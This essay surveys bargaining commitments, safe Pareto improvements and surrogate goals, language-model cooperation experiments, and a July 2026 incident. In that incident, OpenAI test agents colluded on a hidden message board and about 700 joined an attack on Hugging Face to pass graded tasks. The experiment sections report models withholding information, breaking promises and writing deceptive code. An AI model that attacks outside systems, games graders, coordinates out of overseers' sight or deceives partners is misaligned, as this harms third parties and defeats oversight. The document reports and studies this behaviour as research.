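Honest agents can still disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds, in which two players get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks it should get 13 and you 11. If you accept this, you give others a reason to adopt the same idea of fairness. If you refuse anything but 12 each, you may both end up with 8. In your place, Yudkowsky would accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other player. Both do better than 8, but the other player gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing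 to 12 each.

Each player can prepare a list of such offers, starting with the one it considers fair and making each later offer worse for both players. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, they should be able to reach a compromise.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. You would get 11 and the other player 12, which is better for both of you than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that a spiteful player could cut your share under this scheme without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, players lose something when they make an unfair demand.

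In the insist-or-concede game, an agent can follow Yudkowsky's principle by sometimes refusing to concede. If it concedes to an insister 70% of the time, the insister expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, less than the 5 it could get from a compromise. An agent that knows this in advance has no reason to insist. But if the other agent committed to insisting before learning this, the two fight 30% of the time, and the agent that sometimes refuses expects only 2.1.

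### Making conflict less destructive

Agents that cannot agree on who should get what may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to fight. Suppose they agree to simulate a war and honour the result, instead of fighting a real one, if both insist. This raises the payoff from mutual insistence from 0 to 2. If each still insists 40% of the time, each agent's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 4.2 + 0.16 × 2 = 4.52.

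But a milder conflict also gives them less reason to avoid it. If they take the new payoff into account, insisting is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which equals the value of conceding when *p* is ⅔. Conflict then occurs in 44% of meetings, and each agent expects 3.67, less than it did when the war was real. The milder the conflict, the larger this effect:

| Payoff from conflict | Value if each still insists 40% of the time | Chance of insisting if they adjust | Value if they adjust |
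|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 40% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 4.36 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 67% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 100% | 3.00 |

The agents therefore have to bind themselves to bargain as if conflict were still worth 0. Otherwise, each would be tempted to cheat, because against an agent that insists 40% of the time, insisting is now worth 5 and conceding is worth 4.2. An agent that cheats would therefore insist every time, and its honest partner would expect only 2.6.

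A change like this is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country's parliament appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both will have armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

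The parliaments trust their representatives' judgment but cannot predict what they will do. Each parliament could tell its representative not to use the army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. The only difference is that nobody gets hurt if both demand the desert. Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other giving the same one, because otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

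The argument assumes that the representatives ignore any action that is always worse than some other action, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Nobody has to predict which equilibrium the representatives will choose. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, where the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken.

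### Surrogate goals

A single agent can try to make conflict safer by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to draw threats away from its real goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

Suppose an AI worries that others will threaten to blow up its factories. It rewrites itself to care about a worthless statue, and to give in to threats against the statue exactly as often as it would have to threats against the factories. If blowing up the statue costs a threatener slightly less, the threatener will choose the statue. It gets its way as often as before, but when the AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the AI loses the statue instead of its factories.

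DiGiovanni points out that the AI doesn't need to change its preferences so broadly, as long as it responds to the two kinds of threat in the same way. But it may matter whether the AI adopts the surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An AI that has already adopted the goal has something to lose when it decides how much to demand. If its designers set its demands first, knowing that only the statue will be at risk, they may demand more.

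Other agents also have to believe that an agent's preferences have changed. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note that proving someone bargains with altered preferences requires a detailed view of how they make decisions, which is probably impossible when decisions happen in people's heads. They look instead for commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions.

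### Playing the game on paper

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is a "token game", in which players write their choices on paper and commit in advance to what they will really do for each combination of written choices. In their 2026 paper, they use a version of Chicken in which both players get −9 if they both dare and 3 if they both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better for it, but conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the other outcomes total at most 6.

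The players can use this extra value by agreeing that Player 2 will really concede when only one of them dares on paper. Player 1 then makes a payment that leaves the one who dared with 5 and the other with 3. Suitable commitments for the other combinations give each player 4 if both swerve and −2 if both dare. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game has the same structure and nobody has to pretend to have different preferences.

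The insist-or-concede game has no such spare value. Each of its three agreements already gives the agents the largest possible total, 10, so they cannot raise the payoffs of 7, 5 and 3. They can only raise the payoff from conflict, but that is enough to change the structure of the game. Agents that can rewrite their preferences can therefore change the game in a way that ordinary players cannot.

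Agents that can pay outsiders could also play the game only on paper, always compromise in reality, and then make whatever payments are needed to match the result on paper. If both insist in the paper game, each gives the 5 it got from the compromise to an outsider and ends up with nothing, as it would after a war. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this money. If it expects conflict on paper 16% of the time, that right is worth 0.16 × 10 = 1.6. The agents split this price, so each receives 0.8 however it plays, and each now expects 5 in total instead of 4.2.

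Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method can give players the largest total payoff their game allows, if the outsider pays the full expected value. The players must not commit to any strategy before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making conflict more likely. The outsider must be unable to influence how they play, and the players must not use the price to guess each other's strategies. The outsider is making a bet and may lose money. If no outsider will buy, two separate groups of players could swap the rights to each other's payments.

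### Renegotiating after a clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program and follows it if the other side won't renegotiate. If both sides are willing to renegotiate, each program works out what the two ordinary programs would do. When the result would be wasteful, each proposes a better outcome, and they carry it out if their proposals match.

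DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side attempt to take over without using a doomsday device. The resulting conflict is much less destructive.

The proposals might not match, because each agent prefers an improvement that favours itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each program specify a set of results it would accept, and this set can depend on what the other program accepts. They show that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is willing to accept at least a result that gives every agent the payoff from its own least-preferred efficient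 outcome. In the insist-or-concede game, this would give each agent 3 after a clash instead of 0.

Offering this carries little risk for an agent. If the agent insists, the other gets 3 whether it concedes or insists, so the offer does not reward the other for holding out. If the agent offered 5 each after a clash, the other would do better by insisting. But even an offer of 3 makes insisting risk-free, and the last row of the earlier table shows that agents that take this into account will insist every time and get 3 each. The guarantee limits how bad the outcome can be, but it raises the agents' expected payoffs only if they keep bargaining as they did before.

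### Whether agents would accept the change

An agent may therefore refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it expects the other agent to bargain harder afterwards. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two conditions that might reassure it. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

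An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose an AI's developers expect most other AIs to accept simulated wars, so they train it to insist ⅔ of the time against everyone. It treats participants and non-participants alike. But when it meets an agent that fights real wars and insists 40% of the time, the two fight in 27% of meetings instead of 16%. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. DiGiovanni finds the case for it less clear, but sees an advantage in not raising the chance of conflict with agents that refuse to take part.

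Another dispute is about how others would treat agents willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that nobody punishes this willingness, because doing so would usually gain an agent nothing. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that agents might base their demands on crude signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni also concedes that the program behind the guarantee needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. A better program might offer the fallback only to agents that do not raise their demands in response.

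The published results also assume that agents commit without seeing each other's commitments. In a race, an agent might announce a commitment early to influence the others. DiGiovanni writes that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds without this assumption, but that it needs more careful checking.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic doubt about whether a change that is better than the default is also better than everything else an agent could do. In the insist-or-concede game, for example, simulated war raises each agent's expected payoff from 4.2 to 4.52, but an agent that thinks it can commit before the other may prefer to insist and get 7.

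Even agents that want a safe Pareto improvement may disagree about which one to use. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments in token games made improvements available much more often and produced larger gains. But payments tended to make agreement harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways. Changing the players' utility functions tended to leave them less to disagree about.

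DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might sensibly guard against misbehaviour by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

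The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do to keep the option open. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, participants stressed the need to clarify basic concepts and test models for clearly bad behaviour. The agenda that followed in April proposes tests of whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

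## Experiments with language models and self-rewriting programs

The theory so far assumes that agents understand their game and carry out whatever they commit to. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of it on language models, and in one case on programs that evolved from random bytes. Each experiment is relevant to something Yudkowsky's proposal needs, though none had agents draw lots for a sacrifice, as his AIs do.

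### Help that costs nothing

A commenter on *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* pointed out that agents that cared only about the group's total payoff would not have to bind themselves. The simplest way to get such agents would be to tell them to care about the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether this works when agents lose nothing by helping.

In each run, ten copies of one language model played for 20 rounds. Together they held 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks, which required four pieces each. On its turn, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces it held, and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue, but there was no commitment device.

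A group that asked for everything it needed and answered every request would complete about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. General ability barely correlated with the score across the eight models tested, though that is too few models to rule out a link.

Agents could score low because they would not help or because they were bad at the task. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the ideal when software answered every request, so it understood the task, but it reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining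 chip", although the group would have earned more if everyone had shared freely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

The evidence that o3-mini withheld help is weaker. It reached only 17% when software made the requests, but it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, so the large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the ideal. Stating the best policy (asking for what you need, answering requests and submitting at once) raised output by 83%. The experiment does not test commitment, because the agents had no temptation to overcome. But it does count against relying on a shared goal instead, because agents told to value the group did not reliably act as if they did.

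### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play six games for three to five players. One was the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which somebody must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one. In each scenario, the experimenters assigned every player a public announcement of what it would do. The model saw all the announcements and then chose its action in private, with no penalty for acting differently from its own announcement.

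On average, the models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two options, they broke their promises more than 70% of the time when they could gain by it. Their written reasoning usually did not mention that they were breaking a promise.

This is roughly what game theory predicts, since a promise alone does not change the payoffs. But the average overstates how often the models betrayed other players, because they had not chosen the promises and some of the promises were bad for everyone. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, if every player has announced that it won't volunteer, a player that breaks its word and volunteers saves the group.

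Repeating a game should make promises more reliable, but results were mixed in *When Agents Lie* (2026), where groups of identical models played ten rounds. In a public goods game, where free-riding pays, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. A Claude model's rate fell from 100% to 8%. But in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split the bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, the GPT model still broke 92% of its commitments in the last round. A falling rate does not prove that players cooperated more, because an agent can keep its word by promising less.

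### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several devices that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Six models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. For comparison, they also ran the games once with no device.

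Without a commitment device, the newer models nearly always defected. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length were less cooperative than others, but here Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off, and so did a small Qwen model that does not use extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, often cooperated, doing so about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The models that defected were following their instructions correctly, and agents that reason well about their own payoffs are the kind that need a commitment device.

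The devices worked as follows:

- With repetition, a model kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.
- With reputation, it met new partners and saw their records. A more detailed version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- With a mediator, it could let a third party choose its action, according to a plan that everyone had read.
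- With a contract, the players agreed on payments to each other that depended on their actions.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and if the other player delegates, it earns 2 while refusing earns at most 1. A contract can also encourage cooperation by making a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0.

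The models designed these mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the players then voted for the proposals they approved of. Each player could choose whether to use the winning proposal.

The scores below measure the points a model earned, on a scale where 0 is the result of universal defection and 100 is the result of universal cooperation. A model can score below 0 if others exploit it, or above 100 if it benefits from payments or other players' generosity.

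| Device | All six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 9 | −13 |
| Detailed reputation | 23 | 27 | 15 | 28 | 32 | 26 |
| Simple reputation | 32 | 38 | 28 | 33 | 40 | 34 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 59 | 54 | 50 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 87 | 76 | 58 | 24 |
| Contract | 80 | 56 | 106 | 83 | 78 | 45 |

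In theory, each of these devices can support full cooperation, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The large differences therefore reflect how well the models found the cooperative equilibrium. Voting helped with mediators and contracts because it settled which proposal everyone would use, and one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

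Weaker models had trouble with the mediators. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude lost points under contracts because it was occasionally too generous to defectors. Reputation helped least, and it helped even less when records were more detailed. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

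Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earned more points became more common. The score fell to 2 without a device, but rose to at least 99 with repetition, a mediator or a contract, as models that used the device badly became rare.

The results for mediators and contracts matter most for Yudkowsky's warriors, who can't count on later rounds. Delegating to a mediator is the closest an agent comes to rewriting its own code, since it can no longer change its mind. A contract only penalizes desertion, and a penalty would not deter a fighter from deserting a suicide mission.

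Before these tests, researchers had already tried contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Haupt and others found that some kinds of contract rule out wasteful equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally. Researchers had to build reinforcement learning agents for one particular device, whereas a language model can read the rules of any device, so researchers could compare devices using the same players.

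### Language models that read each other's code

Programs written by people have a poor record of analyzing each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which every entry received its opponent's code. The top three entries ignored the code and played at random.

Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner asked them to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

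Prediction is harder in a program game, because an agent must predict how a program will respond to the agent's own code. Accuracy that is high enough for one program may also be too low for a group. A lottery with a unanimity clause requires an agent to judge every program correctly. With 99 programs, an agent that judges each one correctly 88% of the time will almost never do this unless its mistakes tend to occur together.

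Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs for each other to read. Both agents ran the model Kimi K2, and they went through ten stages. In each stage:

1. Each agent looked at the other's previous program and the results so far.
2. It described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a Python program.
3. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game.
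4. The agents saw their scores and could write new programs for the next stage.

Each agent was bound to its program for ten rounds at a time. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour. The researchers gave the agents different instructions. Some were told only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

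The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents concentrated on defending themselves and lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents.

Cooperation did less well in simulated populations where agents with higher scores became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on cooperative agents or on deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their own score always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat works well there and is easy to write. The Coin Game has no equally simple cooperative program.

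The experiment provides only limited evidence about program equilibrium. Programs analysed each other's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat works when each program plays ten rounds, but in a one-shot game a program has no earlier moves to respond to and has to rely on the other program's code.

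*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made the rewriting more systematic. A language model reads the opponent's current program, writes a program in reply, tests it, and revises it using the score and any errors. Lin and colleagues report that this method solves several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The main difficulty in such games is choosing compatible actions, so these experiments do not test whether agents can resist a strong temptation to defect.

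### Strategies in plain English

Glass used nine strategies, each written as a short English text rather than code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as the judge. In every pairing, one strategy was the "dictator", which could split 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. The judge read both texts and decided what the dictator's text required. The two strategies then swapped roles.

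Each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so sharing lowered the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raised the recipient's by 3.43. Each strategy got 6.87 in total across both roles if both shared and 4.11 if neither did. If one kept everything while the other shared, the first got 7.55 and the second got 3.43. The payoffs had the same order as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total score |
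|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous to exploiters | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that show reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
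| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to whom they meet | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

The two strategies that ignored their opponent's text came last, which supports the claim that conditional commitments protect cooperators. The result applies only to this pool, because another author could write a strategy that recognises Mirror and treats it badly.

The third-placed strategy, Chivalry, protects strategies that always share by taking from any strategy that would take from them. The coalition takes from them because their generosity benefits exploiters. Chivalry and the coalition therefore take from each other, although both share with Mirror and take from Selfish. This is a mild version of the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of fairness. It also kept the coalition out of first place. The coalition took from five more strategies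 than Mirror did and gained 0.68 each time, but it lost 3.43 when Chivalry took from it in return.

Glass also calculated which strategies would survive if successful ones spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of random starting mixes led to a population of Mirrors, conditional cooperators and coalition members, in which Generous died out. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry survived and protected Generous. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

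Another calculation ranked the strategies that authors who care only about total welfare could submit, assuming they all choose the same one and the other authors then adapt. Generous ranked eighth out of nine because selfish authors responded with strategies that exploited it. Even purely altruistic authors therefore do better with a conditional strategy.

These results depend partly on the judge. When two Mirrors meet, their texts are consistent with both sharing and taking. Two FairBots settle a similar question by proof, but in one recorded decision the judge settled this one by comparing Mirror to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating. A less charitable judge could have decided otherwise, although two other language models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions. The judge also applied every strategy as written, so no strategy could state one rule and follow another.

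### Programs that overwrite each other

The programs in Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, had no author. The simulation began with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code, and then repeated four steps:

1. Every program received 24 units of energy and a partner, chosen at random in the basic version.
2. The simulation joined the two programs into a loop of 64 bytes. Each could read and overwrite any part of the loop, including its partner's code and its own.
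3. Both programs ran. Every instruction cost 1 unit of energy, and the program with more energy tended to run faster.
4. The simulation cut the loop in half and returned the two halves to the population. Random mutations also changed some of the bytes.

The machine had no built-in reproduction command, so a program could spread only if it contained code to copy itself over its partner, which takes as few as 11 instructions. Programs could also use a STEAL instruction, which took energy from the partner but destroyed a fifth of the energy taken.

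Suppose a program spends 11 units on copying itself, and a theft takes 16. If neither of two programs steals, each has a net gain of 13 units. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and the other loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and we would normally expect programs that meet random partners and remember nothing to defect.

Instead, programs that could copy themselves emerged, and stealing became rare. Jha and colleagues explain that theft leaves the pair with less energy, which slows both programs, so a thief may run out before it finishes copying itself. Programs that don't steal build up reserves and run faster in later meetings. In one recorded meeting, such a program interrupted a thief and overwrote it.

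Stealing remained limited but did not disappear when the researchers changed the conditions. To check whether mutations kept breaking the code for stealing, they turned mutation off and added some thieves to a random population, where thieves never exceeded 20%. They also tested whether stealing was too wasteful to spread by varying the loss of stolen energy between 5% and 75%, but thieves still averaged between 17% and 21% of the population. Changing the amount taken in each theft had a larger effect, with averages between 8% and 31%.

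A simpler model helps to explain why. Each agent in it always cooperates or always defects, and the agent with more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. Two cooperators gain 2 each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. A defector that meets a cooperator gains 3.5, and the cooperator loses 2. The result depends on the order of events:

| Order of events | Who takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, use the new energy levels to decide who copies itself, copy | Defectors |
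| Use the old energy levels to decide who copies itself, interact, copy | Cooperators |
| Use the old energy levels to decide who copies itself, copy, interact | Cooperators |

In the first order, a defector can immediately use its gain to win the right to copy itself. In the second, the gain comes too late to affect that decision. In the third, both agents have the same strategy by the time they interact, so a defector has nobody to exploit. When agents could also inherit different orders from each other, cooperators took over if mutual defection reduced energy or left it unchanged. They kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual defection increased energy.

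Fixing in advance which program will copy is a little like rewriting oneself before the draw, because in both cases a later gain from defecting can't change what is already settled. But these programs change through mutation and through being overwritten by other programs, and they survive if the changes happen to help. They don't foresee a temptation and bind themselves against it. Cooperation also has a narrow meaning here, since a "cooperative" program leaves its partner's energy alone while replacing its partner's code with its own. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about agents that deliberately pre-commit than about populations whose code keeps changing.

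Cooperation persisted in a harder version where programs earned most of their energy by doing sums. Each program earned more when both partners solved a joint problem than when both solved their own, but a program earned the most by solving its own problem while its partner solved the joint one. The population came to favour the joint problem, especially when programs interacted only with their neighbours.

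Other rule changes were less favourable. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations with random partners got stuck with simple programs and little energy, while populations whose members met only their neighbours did well. In another version, programs could give energy away as well as steal it, and the program with more energy always ran first. When each theft took a fixed 16 units and programs used energy to run instructions, stealing spread through much of the population.

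### Who enforced the commitments

In the experiments with binding commitments, the researchers' software enforced the commitments by carrying out the mediators' plans, collecting the payments and running each program exactly as submitted. No language model could show its opponent one program and run another, or restore its old code halfway through a game. The results therefore show what agents do when the problem of checking a rewrite has already been solved.

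The experiments also tested the binding devices on an easy version of the free-rider problem, because the devices covered only two or three players. In the public goods game used by Tewolde and colleagues, everyone gets 1 if all three defect. If one player refuses to cooperate and the other two go ahead, those two still get 1 each, so they lose nothing by calling off the deal to punish the refuser. In the lottery for warriors, the 99 remaining AIs would each give up almost 26 by surrendering instead of going to war without the one that refused. None of these experiments tested whether agents would keep a unanimity clause when enforcing it meant losing that much.

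Most of the language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and today's models may behave differently. Their payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so losing points had no consequences for them outside the game. By contrast, Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that ended their own runs in 2026 to obtain information for others. The results may also mainly reflect the models' ability to solve textbook problems when told to maximise their points. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect that this is partly because the game appears so often in their training data.

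## AI agents that gave up their own runs for a group, July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

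About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The group was trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of its members could not solve. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any model. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly released model.

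Each agent had a single attempt at its task, called a run, with a limited budget of computation. The run ended when the agent submitted an answer, used up its budget or broke something it needed. An agent that gave up its run therefore lost any remaining chance of passing. Many agents thought they had almost no chance, because they believed the grader would disqualify them for something they had already done, which they called being "poisoned". But OpenAI's grader made no such check, so some of them may have given up runs they could have passed.

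The group learned from experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. Some of these experiments produced a result only after the agent's run was over, so only the other agents could use it. In one case, agent 53927, which had little budget left, agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. It promised to report back but never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew more worried, then declared it permanently lost and warned everyone against repeating the test.

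### How the group found volunteers

On July 9, an agent called 49903 suggested an experiment that would send information about the grader to the board after an agent had submitted its answer. The first volunteers were several agents near the end of their budgets, who tried it almost at once without being recruited. A few got a result, and then interest faded.

An agent called PHASEONE[big] revived the idea. ("[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI withheld.) It was one of the board's main coordinators and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It put long-running agents in charge of the experiments and told them to recruit others that were close to running out of budget. None of the attempts on July 10 seems to have worked. Early the next day, the recruiters found an agent called URI23816B. A dozen or more agents offered it technical help, and the group learned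 a little more about the grader from its experiment.

Recruiters also approached agents that believed they were poisoned. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* lists these and agents nearing the end of their runs as the two sources of recruits. Some exchanges included a form of consent. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for a death that the player cannot undo. The volunteer thought it was poisoned and had no way to fix this, noted that its team was asking, and decided to run the experiment.

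### Choosing those with the least to lose

Yudkowsky's AIs draw lots, so every member runs the same risk. The recruiters instead looked for agents whose runs seemed least valuable, which can greatly reduce the number of passes a group loses. Suppose that 80 out of 100 agents each have a 50% chance of passing, the other 20 each have a 2% chance, and the group needs ten volunteers who will certainly fail. An equal lottery picks, on average, eight agents with good prospects and two with poor ones, so the group loses 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.02 = 4.04 expected passes. If all ten come from the agents with poor prospects, it loses only 0.2. Even one extra pass among the other agents would then make the experiments worthwhile, whereas with a lottery they would have to produce more than four.

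Such volunteers are also easier to hold to their word, because a recruit with poor prospects gives up only a 2% chance of passing, while most losers of the lottery would have to give up a 50% chance.

Agents that did not yet know their own prospects would probably prefer this rule to a lottery, since it lowers each agent's expected loss. But the agents on the board had never agreed to it, and by the time a recruiter approached one, it already knew its budget was low or believed it was poisoned. It was like one of Yudkowsky's fighters after the draw, except that it had not agreed to the draw beforehand. The recruiter had to persuade it to accept a loss that most of the others would avoid.

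The rule also depends on someone judging the agents' prospects correctly. An agent can exaggerate its chances to avoid selection, and a recruiter has a reason to play them down. In this case, the agents falsely believed they were poisoned. If the 20 agents in the example actually had the same 50% chance as everyone else, the group would lose five passes by choosing ten of them, as many as it would lose with a lottery. A lottery avoids this kind of error because it doesn't require an estimate of anyone's prospects.

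### An agent that tried to delay

The agent KAM1196A came closest to the position of a warrior who has promised to fight and then loses the draw. It agreed to take part in an experiment that would leave it unable to complete its own task if the experiment failed. At that stage it reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

KAM1196A later asked to delay the experiment for two hours. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that the agent wanted this time to keep working on its task. Another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed it to go ahead, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and would lose nothing, and that the information "saves hundreds". It asked KAM1196A to "please honor commit".

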